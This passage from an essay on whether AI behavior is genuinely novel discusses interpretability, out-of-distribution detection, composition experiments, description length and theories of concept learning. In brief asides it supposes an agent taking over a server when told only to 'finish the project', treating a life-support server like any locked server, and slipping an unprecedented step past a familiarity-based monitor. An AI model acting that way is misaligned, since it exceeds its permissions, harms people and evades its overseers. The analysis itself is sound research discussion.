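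A more general problem is that an alignment map with no limit on its complexity can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, assuming, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm. They also tested a task in which a model reads a sentence like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to name Juana. With flexible maps, they got 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

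However, these maps failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the map's training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard focus on generalization in their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They accept that, in a minimal sense, every such network implements every such algorithm, but they deny that every implementation explains much. A good explanation should predict what the system does with new inputs. For example, if a child compares two pairs by checking whether the items in each pair match, the child should also succeed when the pairs are arrows instead of faces. A mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to predict that. This seems the right standard for judging whether a behavior is new, because we make that judgment to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

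Researchers have usually guarded against overly flexible maps by allowing only linear ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this isn't enough. Suppose one direction in the activations separates sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and an unrelated direction pushes the answer up or down by ten. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the "carry" moves the answer by ten even if the model never connects them. They found such a map for Llama 3.1 8B, using a rotation and a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. When they deleted both coordinates, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for deletions. In another model, the same method made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, although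 English verbs don't depend on gender.

In ordinary language models, a single answer can also have more than one explanation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with the values they had when the model was given only the first step made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28 cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to cause this change. Yavuz also found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities, because setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. That test alone would not show whether the neurons carried information about the particular city. Giving them their values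 from other capital questions changed almost nothing, and they held nearly the same values for every question, so there was no sign that they did.

Different circuits don't always mean different abstractions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with rare words also worked for common ones, and swapping internal states between the conditions didn't impair copying. The alternative circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not interchangeable, so researchers have to check each case. If several abstractions remain after these checks and imply different answers about whether a behavior is new, the evidence doesn't yet support either answer.

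### How a representation can hide novelty

Even if a researcher has found the right representation, it may make an unfamiliar input look familiar. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) define novelty relative to an agent. They score an input by the distance between its internal representation and that of the nearest training class, and call the input novel if the score passes a threshold. Differences that the representation discards can't affect this score.

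Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same features as familiar ones. A classifier that only has to tell cats from dogs need not keep information that distinguishes a cat from a fox. In the extreme case, a fox and a cat produce identical activations throughout a layer. If the later layers get their input only from that layer, the network must respond to both in the same way. Calling the fox "not new" is correct relative to that layer and predicts the output well, but it doesn't help someone who needs the network to distinguish foxes from cats. Likewise, an agent might treat a hospital's life-support server like any other locked server.

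Different inputs probably rarely produce exactly the same activations in a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that this almost surely doesn't happen in a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random initial weights, at least with perfectly precise numbers. The usual worry is therefore that the activations differ too little to affect a distance score or the later layers.

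In 2022, the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer proposed a related explanation for how image classifiers detect unfamiliar objects. The best detectors at the time used the classifier's scores for known classes and flagged an image if even the highest score was low. Under their familiarity hypothesis, such detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, an image with both a familiar object and an unfamiliar one will pass as familiar, because the familiar object supplies the expected features. A monitor that checked an agent's actions this way could miss one unprecedented step among nine routine ones. It could also raise false alarms when poor lighting hides the features of a familiar object.

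Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, provide evidence about how networks process unfamiliar images, though they don't test either idea directly. They gave two image classifiers 100 pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art that was not among the classifiers' training labels, and 100 microscope images. For each kind of image, they averaged the activations just before the final layer and measured how far each image's activations were from that average. The activations for rangoli and microscope images were much less consistent than those for cats, dogs or cars, and the classifiers assigned these images to many unrelated labels. A monitor that read the activations would therefore have some sign that an image was unusual, even when the classifier gave it a familiar label.

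However, the activations didn't reflect every difference between pictures. Activations for roads in Turkey differed clearly from the average for roads in India, but activations for standing cats were about as close to the average for sleeping cats as those for other sleeping cats were. By this measure, the networks largely did not distinguish standing cats from sleeping ones, although any person would see the difference, perhaps because nothing in their training had required them to represent it.

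### The convex hull

One geometric definition of novelty seems to avoid choosing features at all. The convex hull of a set of training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is the set of all their weighted averages,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \quad \text{with } w_i \geq 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

In two dimensions, the convex hull of the training points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A test point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it counts as extrapolation, which people may take to mean that the point is new.

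In high dimensions, almost every test point lies outside the hull of the training points. The hull can contain a test point only if some training point lies at least as far from the center in the test point's direction. If each of 100 coordinates varies independently on a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a typical test point is about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ from the center, but a training point usually extends only about 1 in any fixed direction. The chance that a given training point extends at least 10 in the test point's direction is about $8 \times 10^{-24}$, so the hull is unlikely to contain the test point without something like $10^{23}$ training points. The number needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

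The best-known use of this argument is *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) by Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun. They argued against the common belief that neural networks work well because they interpolate. They cited a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, which implies that when points are spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the samples unless there are more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. For $d = 100$, that is about 11 trillion. They also found that test images from standard datasets fell outside the hull of the training images, and that the same was true in networks' learned representations with as few as 30 dimensions.

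If nearly every test point is outside the hull, including ordinary pictures of cats that the network classifies correctly, then we learn almost nothing about a particular point from the fact that it is outside. We therefore can't conclude that networks constantly do something new. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun themselves concluded that this definition of extrapolation is a poor guide to how well a model generalizes.

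Something inside the convex hull of the training data can still be unfamiliar. The average of a training photograph of a cat and one of a truck is inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure and may resemble nothing in training. A little random noise can also move a training image outside the hull of the original images without changing what anyone would say it shows.

Whether a point lies inside the convex hull also depends on the coordinates. Rotating or stretching the space doesn't change the answer, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can move a point from inside the hull to outside it without losing any information. The geometric definition therefore still requires choosing a representation, such as raw pixels or a layer's activations.

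## What it shows that a behavior is built from known parts

The convex hull test counts almost every input as new. The building-block argument, which the skeptic used on the burglary, implies that nothing a model does is ever new, because all of it is only an arrangement of parts the model already had.

The claim about arrangement is often true. The mistake is in the step from "built from known parts" to "not new", and an exact definition of closure makes this easier to see. Start with the primitives $P$. At each stage, add everything that one use of a combining rule in $C$ can make from what is already there. The closure is everything that appears at some stage:

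$$\mathcal{L}_0 = P, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{n+1} = \mathcal{L}_n \cup \{c(x_1,\dots,x_k) : c \in C,\ x_i \in \mathcal{L}_n\}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(P,C) = \bigcup_{n} \mathcal{L}_n.$$

Momennejad and Raileanu give the natural numbers as an example. They are the closure of 0 under the rule "add one", so one primitive and one rule produce infinitely many numbers. The same happens with any finite set of primitives if at least one rule can be applied repeatedly to its own results.

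An infinite closure is therefore easy to get, and Momennejad and Raileanu say that its size is not the criterion for open-ended intelligence, since badly chosen primitives give an infinite closure as easily as good ones. For example, the symbols 0 and 1, with the rule that any string may follow any other, produce every possible computer file. That closure includes next year's novels, but nobody would say that a person who knows the two symbols already has them. Momennejad and Raileanu see the real problem as finding the smallest $P$ and $C$ whose closure covers the tasks of interest.

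### The Riemann hypothesis

The building-block argument proves too much, because the same reasoning leads to a plainly false conclusion in mathematics, where the primitives and rules are completely explicit.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from Lean's axioms and rules. People can use any software to construct a proof because, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the kernel will reject an invalid one.

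The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the kernel accepted all 175,187 files and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. If $P$ is Lean's axioms and $C$ its rules, this shows that the proof lies in $\mathcal{L}(P,C)$. The axioms and rules existed before Alpöge began, so the proof was already available in principle to anyone with Lean.

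The proof was still new. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified it the next day, and in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) they look forward to explanations of its "new ideas". The building-block argument implies that neither this proof nor any other correct proof that a person or machine could write in Lean contains anything new.

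Because the proof is in the closure, a mechanical search would eventually find it. A program could generate every possible Lean file, shortest first, and submit each one to the kernel, but there would be far too many files for this to be practical. Even if the proof had only 76,000 lines, as a later version does, and each line had only two options, there would be $2^{76{,}000}$ candidates, or about $10^{22{,}878}$, compared with roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

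The argument also fails if the primitives are larger than the rules of logic. A skeptic could fairly prefer much larger units, because mathematicians and language models work with them and they better describe how the proof came about. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline of the work lists determinants and theta lifts, both established tools, and that Claude suggested how long to make a chain of theta lifts. But number theorists had these tools for decades while the problem stayed open, so knowing the tools wasn't the same as having the proof.

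The skeptic has picked a description $\varphi$ that records only which rules or tools a proof uses, so this proof was certain to count as "not new" before anyone read it. If $\varphi$ instead records which theorem a proof establishes, this one was new. A behavior outside the closure would require a new primitive, but a behavior inside it can be anything from a routine act to a famous discovery.

### Having the parts without the combination

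A more practical version of the argument is that a model with all the parts was already able to produce the combination. Researchers can test this claim because it is about what the model can produce.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, 25 functions that each change a string of characters. For example, func_16 reduces a run of the same letter to one, and func_15 puts quotation marks around each letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" should give «a»«b». The function names are meaningless, so the model couldn't guess from them what the functions do.

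To teach the model the functions, the researchers showed it the function definitions and had it write out solutions. They then trained it on only the correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. They removed the definitions from this training data, so the model had to remember what each function does. Next they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only when its final answer to a problem was correct.

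One version of the model was trained only on single functions in this last stage. It reached about 90% accuracy on them, but less than 25% on pairs and near zero on deeper nesting. If errors at each step were independent, 90% accuracy per step would have given $0.9^2 = 81\%$ on pairs and $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ at depth three. So errors on single functions weren't the main reason the model failed. When Yuan and colleagues had another model classify its answers at depth three, most of the failures came from ignoring the nesting or misreading its structure.

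Another version of the model practiced on pairs of functions. The researchers split the functions into two groups, so that the test pairs used functions that had never appeared in a training pair. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% at depth three and from 1% to 15% at depth four, although the model had never practiced on more than two functions at once. The model's reach grew, but the closure stayed the same, because the model knew the same functions as before and could nest them in the same ways.

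Correct examples of pairs weren't enough to produce this gain. As a control, Yuan and colleagues used rejection fine-tuning on the same pair problems. That model got 15% of the test pairs right and never exceeded 2.6% at depth three, while the model trained with reinforcement learning got 64% of the pairs right. Even the reinforcement learning model did worse at depth three than independent errors would predict. Its 64% on pairs implies 80% accuracy per step, which would give 51% at depth three, but it got 27%.

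The ability to combine skills seems to be partly separate from the skills themselves. The researchers also tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After practicing combining string functions, which involve no arithmetic, it solved 35%. The same practice did not help a model that lacked the basic Countdown skills.

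How far a model reaches also depends on how many attempts it gets. Language models choose their words partly at random and give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts a model would eventually produce every combination. Yuan and colleagues point out that any reasonable model would then have a perfect score. If the chance of success is $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

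$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If an action has probability $p = 0.001$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is 0.1% in one attempt and 63% in a thousand. A statement about reach is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts. A test of twenty runs would almost certainly miss an action that could happen every day in a system that people run a million times a day.

This affects a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new. Some researchers had concluded that it only makes existing abilities more reliable, because untrained models catch up when they get enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues also saw the gap close with more attempts on single functions and pairs. But at depth five, the advantage of the model that had practiced combining functions grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The untrained model would presumably catch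 up eventually, but needing vastly more attempts is still a difference in what a model can do.

### The same parts in different arrangements

Nesting functions more deeply mostly means doing more of the same thing. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) criticize earlier work, including that of Yuan and colleagues, for testing only deeper nesting. They distinguish length generalization, which is solving larger problems than those in training, from compositional generalization, which is putting familiar parts into an unfamiliar structure of the same size.

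They also used Countdown, where the structure of a solution is easy to see. The answer $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4 = 16$, for example, has the pattern $A \times B \times C + D$. The usual way of generating puzzles heavily favors simple patterns, since there are 120 ways to write the sum of four numbers but only one way to write $A/(B - C/D)$. The researchers therefore chose each pattern about equally often, then found numbers to fit it.

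Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68–75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41–45% of those with six. To test compositional generalization, the researchers removed the pattern $A/B + C$ and all its four-number extensions from training. The smallest model still learned to use these patterns, which were new as wholes although division and addition were familiar.

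Before this training, the model could already write expressions with the missing patterns, but very rarely did so for puzzles that needed them. It mainly lacked a good selection step. So observing a model produce a combination somewhere doesn't show that it will produce that combination when a problem needs it.

The models also did worse on some arrangements than on others with the same number of operations. The table shows how often a model's expression was correct when the final operation was a division.

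| Numbers on each side of the division | Example | Smallest model (1.5B) | Largest model (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | $(A+B)/(C-D)$ | 88% | 91% |
| Three and one | $(A \times B + C)/D$ | 77% | 83% |
| One and three | $A/(B - C/D)$ | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the last arrangement to a lookahead bottleneck. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to dividing $A$ by something before it has written the complicated part. The explanation is plausible for the small model, but the evidence is weaker for the large 7B model, which did slightly better on subtraction when the complicated part came last (86% against 84%). In either case, a list of what a model knows doesn't predict which arrangements it can manage.

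### Skills that work only alone

Training a model on parts may not prepare it for the situations that arise when those parts are combined. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert and delete items in data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single operations made models better at those operations but little or no better at sequences that mixed them, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was largest on a task in which the model had to work through separate branches and merge the results. Models trained on single operations did almost perfectly on the parts of this task, but their accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

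He and colleagues offer two reasons. An early mistake spoils every step after it, and a sequence leads to intermediate states that practice on single operations may never include. The second reason helps explain why the independence calculation can be so far off. A model that is 90% accurate on the inputs in a single-skill test may not be 90% accurate on whatever the previous skill produces.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (November 2026) removed the need for the model to choose skills. The researchers left each language model's weights unchanged and trained small blocks of 20 input vectors. Each block made the model perform one operation when placed in front of the input. One block shifted a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighboring digits, which turns that result into 66747328. Other blocks edited a name or a total in a record. The researchers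 told the model which blocks to use and in what order by putting them in the prompt.

With two blocks in front of the same input, mean accuracy was at most 7.6% for every model tested. When the model was run once with the first block and then given its own answer with the second, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%. Both procedures used the same model and skills, but the two-call version also gave the model extra computation and a written intermediate result. What a system can do therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. An agent that can save notes or call itself again may manage combinations that the model alone can't.

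Training the blocks next to each other helped, but mostly with the partners they were trained beside. On two Qwen models, blocks trained beside fixed partners reached median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% with those partners. The researchers then replaced the partners with other blocks that had independently learned the same operations. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, yet accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. Two blocks that both "shift left" can therefore differ in which blocks they combine with, and a list of primitives that treats them as the same gives the wrong closure for the system.

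Separately learned skills can still work together. Median accuracy was 100% when the digit blocks were combined with operations that the models had learned earlier and that had been present when the blocks were trained. *When Skills Fail to Compose* didn't find a common internal cause of the failures, and it tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters that answered without writing out their reasoning.

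Models can also fail when they have to work out from examples that a task combines simpler ones. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) put examples of two simple tasks in the prompt, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with examples of both together. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at combining them. The models often did only one of the two, as if the problem were just that familiar task.

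Nearly all of these failures came from small or older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. Claude's part in the Riemann proof is evidence that those systems can do much more. But one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that a model that has learned the parts can always combine them, and these experiments found many.

### Measuring novelty in bits

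Membership in the closure is a yes-or-no matter, and the answer is nearly always yes. Description length gives a more useful, graded measure. It is the number of bits needed to specify a behavior to someone who already knows the primitives. If a behavior has $n$ steps and there are $m$ equally long codewords for the options at each step, the length is

$$n \log_2 m.$$

The agent from the earlier example has four skills, so each step takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to specify, and its run of push, climb, take and open takes 8 bits. Suppose each skill consists of ten moves, each in one of four directions. The same run is then 40 moves, which take 80 bits to specify. An agent that has only the directions would have to get all 80 bits right, while one that has the skills would have to get only 8 right. The run is in the closure of each agent's primitives, but it is much closer to what the second agent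 already has.

A skeptic could try to lower the cost by declaring the whole run to be one primitive. To prevent this, we can also charge for defining the primitives:

$$\text{total length} = L(P) + L(b \mid P).$$

Here $L(P)$ is the number of bits needed to define the primitives, and $L(b \mid P)$ is the number needed to describe the behavior $b$ once they are known. Defining "the whole run" as a primitive takes the 80 bits that the skeptic hoped to save. Defining the four skills also takes 80 bits, 20 for each, but the skills can be reused. Two different runs of four skills take $80 + 8 + 8 = 96$ bits in total, compared with 160 as separate lists of moves. Momennejad and Raileanu use the same principle, called minimum description length, to choose primitives by looking for the smallest set of functions that can reconstruct all the successful solutions in training.

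If the model learned the whole run as a unit, perhaps by practicing it thousands of times, then one short codeword is the right description and the run is hardly new. The definitions of codewords can be left out of the description's length only when there is evidence that the model has learned them.

The number of bits also depends on the code. With equally long codewords, the run takes 8 bits. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more common options, as Morse code does for the letter E. The ideal length for a behavior with probability $p(b)$ is $-\log_2 p(b)$ bits. If each of the four skills in the run was the usual choice at that point in training, with probability 1/2, the run takes 4 bits. If each had a probability of 1/16, the same four skills take 16 bits.

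Mathematicians have partly solved this problem by showing that the shortest descriptions of a behavior in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, because one can always add a program that translates between the languages. But the translator may be far longer than 80 bits, so this doesn't help with a short run. As with a behavior descriptor, an evaluator should fix the code in advance, basing it on how often the model used each learned unit in training.

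Even with a fixed code, the length of a written description is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. Five days after Alpöge released his 17 million lines, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same theorems, so the original was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. Alpöge said his code was "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. No general method can find the shortest description of everything, so an evaluator can't rule out a still shorter one.

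Description length doesn't measure how hard a combination is to carry out, either. Naming an ordered pair of Yuan and colleagues' 25 functions takes only $2 \log_2 25 \approx 9.3$ bits, and the test problems told the model which pair to apply. The version that had practiced only single functions still failed more than three-quarters of the time. A model is more likely to reach a behavior that has a short description in learned units, but only a test can show whether it does.

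There is also a loophole. "The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's kernel accepts, in order of length" is a very short description of a proof that took enormous effort to find. It works because ordinary description length ignores computing time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes it:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \bigl(|p| + \log_2 t(p)\bigr),$$

where $t(p)$ is how many steps the program $p$ takes, and the other symbols mean the same as in Solomonoff's prior. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. For the four-skill agent, "try every sequence of 40 moves until the door opens" is a short program, but it may have to try $2^{80}$ sequences, which adds about 80 bits. If the program tries sequences of four skills instead, it needs at most 256 attempts, which adds only about 8.

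## What a behavior outside the learned vocabulary would be

The four-skill agent can put its skills in any order, but no order will pick a lock, because that takes a primitive the agent doesn't have. In a neural network, the strictest case is a behavior that depends on a distinction its features don't represent, such as whether a locked server runs life support. The network would have to learn a new feature first.

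The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can acquire a new primitive concept by learning. He was writing about people, but the argument also applies to machines.

### Fodor's argument

Fodor published the argument in 1975 and later restated it in three steps, at a symposium transcribed in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005):

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against evidence.
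2. A learner has to state its hypotheses in concepts it already has. It therefore can't learn a primitive concept, because it would need that concept to state the right hypothesis.
3. Most concepts are primitive, meaning that they can't be built from simpler ones.

People therefore don't learn most of their concepts. In a typical laboratory experiment, someone sees labeled shapes and works out that a "dax" is anything small or red. They can do this only if they can already think "small", "red" and "or", so they learn only which of the available combinations the word stands for.

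The first two steps also imply that learning can't increase expressive power, the range of things a system can represent. Combining old concepts doesn't extend that range. A new primitive would, but the learner can't get one by testing hypotheses. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this to programming in Python, where no program can let the language express something it couldn't express before.

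Most critics attacked the third step, and by 2005 Fodor thought he could do without it. He argued that to test whether "bachelor" means "unmarried man", a learner must think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. He concluded that people can't learn even the concepts that have definitions. He allowed that some concepts might not be innate, since people might acquire them by a process other than learning, such as imprinting.

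In a neural network, the hypotheses are the possible settings of the weights. Rule and Piantadosi point out that the network's design determines which settings are possible, and training only moves from one to another. In this sense, training never produces a feature the design didn't already allow.

### Carey's reply

The psychologist Susan Carey agrees that most everyday concepts are primitive but rejects the first two steps. One of her examples in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky, finds the point the stars rotate around, and stores the pattern of stars there as north. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium where the sky turned around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. Carey says the bird neither chooses among hypotheses nor builds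 its idea of north out of simpler ideas. Rule and Piantadosi answer that the bird may have the concept from the start and only learn where north is.

Carey's main example is counting. Many American children can recite the number words soon after they turn two, but they don't know what the words mean. They learn the meaning of "one" first, "two" about seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four". They understand how counting works for the rest of their list only after reciting it for a year and a half or more. Carey calls the process Quinean bootstrapping. The memorized words begin as placeholders that mean nothing beyond their order. The child then notices that, for small sets, the next word goes with one more object, and extends this to the rest of the list.

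According to Carey, the result is new because none of the child's earlier ways of representing number could represent exactly ten. Infants can track about three individual objects. They can also estimate the size of larger sets, but not well enough to tell ten from eleven. Toddlers know words like "a" and "some" and the difference between singular and plural, but these don't specify ten either.

### A program that learns to count

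Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a computer model of this leap. Its hypotheses are short programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. The primitives include testing whether a set has one, two or three members, removing a member, finding the next word in the count list, and running the whole program again on a different set. The model favors short programs that fit the examples, and it eventually finds one equivalent to this:

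$$\text{count}(S) = \begin{cases} \text{``one''} & \text{if } S \text{ has one member} \\ \text{next}\bigl(\text{count}(S \text{ minus one member})\bigr) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Given three ducks, the program removes one, then another, leaving a set of one. It returns "one" for that set, and the two postponed "next" steps turn this into "two" and then "three".

Piantadosi and colleagues' model was partly a reply to critics who thought bootstrapping was circular. A few small examples also fit a number system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. The critics argued that a child who never considers such a system must already have the natural numbers. The model can express systems that start again and learns them if the examples support them, so the correct system doesn't have to be the only one available.

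This does not refute Fodor on expressive power. Carey points out that the model's primitives could express the meaning of every number word before it saw any examples. She doubts that toddlers have such a full set of logical tools, but admits that researchers have hardly studied the question. If infants turned out to have enough logic to define the integers, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count adds expressive power.

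In *Innate and Learned* (2014), the philosopher Georges Rey sides with Fodor, arguing that bootstrapping presupposes the expressive power it is supposed to explain. A child has to understand the analogy between the word list and the sizes of sets, and must somehow pick one of the infinitely many rules that fit a few examples, which is the problem of "grue" again. For Rey, a person has a concept if it could ever become available to them for thought. Carey calls this "unproblematic, but empty", since it implies that anyone who ever comes to understand quarks had the concept at birth.

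Rey's claim is true in the same way as the claim that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was already derivable in Lean, and it tells us about as little. To predict behavior, we need to answer Carey's question of what a learner can use now and what has to happen before it can use more.

### What a system can express briefly enough to use

Rule and Piantadosi argue that people cannot gain expressive power, because they think the human mind is already Turing-universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. An AI agent that can write and run its own programs is universal in the same idealized sense. If a behavior is outside the learned vocabulary only when the system could never compute it, nothing such an agent does is outside its vocabulary.

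Real systems have limits, and within those limits learning can make new things expressible. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a thought that needs six primitives. If it groups three of the primitives under one new symbol and the other three under another, which psychologists call chunking, the same thought takes only two symbols, so the mind can form it.

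They also propose treating possession of a concept as a matter of degree. If specifying a concept $c$ takes $T(c)$ bits in total, and a learner needs $R(c)$ of them from its environment before it can represent $c$, then its degree of possession is

$$T(c) - R(c).$$

They illustrate this with four word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. Each word processor has a full keyboard, so all four can display any text.

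| What the word processor has besides the keyboard | Bits the user must supply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 587,000 |
| An unlabeled button for each of 4,850 sentences | About 52,400 |
| An unlabeled button for each of 19 chapters | About 57 |
| One button for the whole book | Almost none |

The user of the third version only has to choose the right one of $19!$ possible orders, and $\log_2 19! \approx 57$. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for the sentence buttons, but they seem to have used natural logarithms there.)

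An evaluator could ask the same thing about the GPU case. If an agent takes over a server after reading only "finish the project", most of the route came from what it had learned, whereas if a user had to dictate every command, most of it came from the user. The evaluator would also have to count what the agent picks up during the task, such as a password in a file.

Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that people can learn concepts by testing hypotheses without circularity. His argument concerns learners that generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner might take a very long time to generate the same hypothesis twice, so he says the learner can't really represent a hypothesis until it has found and labeled it. Similarly, a strategy that a language model would produce once in a million attempts becomes available every time if the model writes it into notes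 that it will read again.

### Changing the space instead of searching it

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990). The first combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. The second explores an existing style or set of rules to find something new within it, such as another melody in a familiar key. The third transforms the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Her examples of the third kind include Arnold Schoenberg, who dropped the requirement that a piece have a home key.

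In 2006, the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalized Boden's idea in a way that makes transforming a space look like another kind of exploring, even though it sounds like what Fodor thought learning couldn't do. He described a creative system by three sets of rules. The first, $R$, determines which of all conceivable items belong to the space. The second determines how the system moves from item to item, and the third determines how it values what it finds. Transforming the space means replacing $R$. But the possible sets of rules also form a space, and a system that looks for a better set is exploring that space.

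For example, the rule "four steps, each using one of four skills" gives the agent a space of 256 runs. If the agent changes the rule to five steps, it gets 1,024 runs, none of which was in the old space. An observer who treats the four-step rule as fixed will call this a transformation. Another observer might say the space always included runs of any length, and the agent only picked a different length.

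Wiggins's version therefore moves the dispute up a level without ending it. A skeptic can always describe a wider space that includes the change, just as Fodor can treat every trained network as a point in the space of possible weights. The best way to choose a level is probably to ask which rules stayed the same throughout training. If the agent had always chosen its own number of steps, choosing five is exploring. If every training run had stopped at four steps and the agent found a way around the limit, it did something its training never required.

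The wider space may also account for most of the success. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM seemed to invent mathematical concepts by making small changes to Lisp programs. Cao and Yang recount that Lenat later attributed much of this success to Lisp itself, because random changes to short Lisp programs often produced meaningful mathematics.

### How DreamCoder adds to its vocabulary

Library learning is the clearest case of a program that makes its own primitives. The best-known example is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021. It starts with a few basic operations and a collection of tasks, and repeats three stages. First, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, guided by a neural network. Then it adds the most useful recurring fragments of its solutions to its library as named functions. Finally, it trains the neural network on its solutions and on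 programs it generates from the enlarged library.

The repeated fragment doesn't have to be visible in the original code. A program that doubles every number in a list may look quite different from one that subtracts 1 from every number. DreamCoder rewrites programs in equivalent forms until their common structure appears. In this case the structure is "do the following to every item", with a slot for the operation.

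A new primitive can shorten an agent's solutions by more bits than its definition takes. Suppose the four-skill agent has solved ten tasks in ten steps each, and each solution contains push-climb-take twice. At 2 bits a step, the solutions take 200 bits. If the agent gains a primitive called "fetch" that stands for those three steps, each solution shrinks to six steps, though each step now takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits because there are five options. The solutions then take about 139 bits and the definition of "fetch" takes 6, for a total of about 145.

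Later searches benefit more. A task that requires five fetches in a row used to take 15 steps, with $4^{15}$, or about a billion, possible sequences. It now takes five steps, with $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences. An agent limited to two million attempts would almost certainly have failed before and will now succeed. But its closure hasn't changed, since replacing each "fetch" with the three original steps produces the same behavior. Fodor could accept all of this and still say the agent has gained no expressive power.

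DreamCoder learned to sort a list using a function it had built for finding the $n$th largest number, which used functions it had built earlier. The solution had five function calls, but would have had 32 if written in the original operations. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a brute-force search would have taken more than $10^{72}$ years to find that longer version.

In 2023, a system called Stitch found such fragments thousands of times faster than earlier systems had, and another, LILO, combined Stitch with a language model that wrote programs and gave the new functions readable names. The same year, an agent called Voyager used a language model to play Minecraft and saved its successful programs as skills to reuse.

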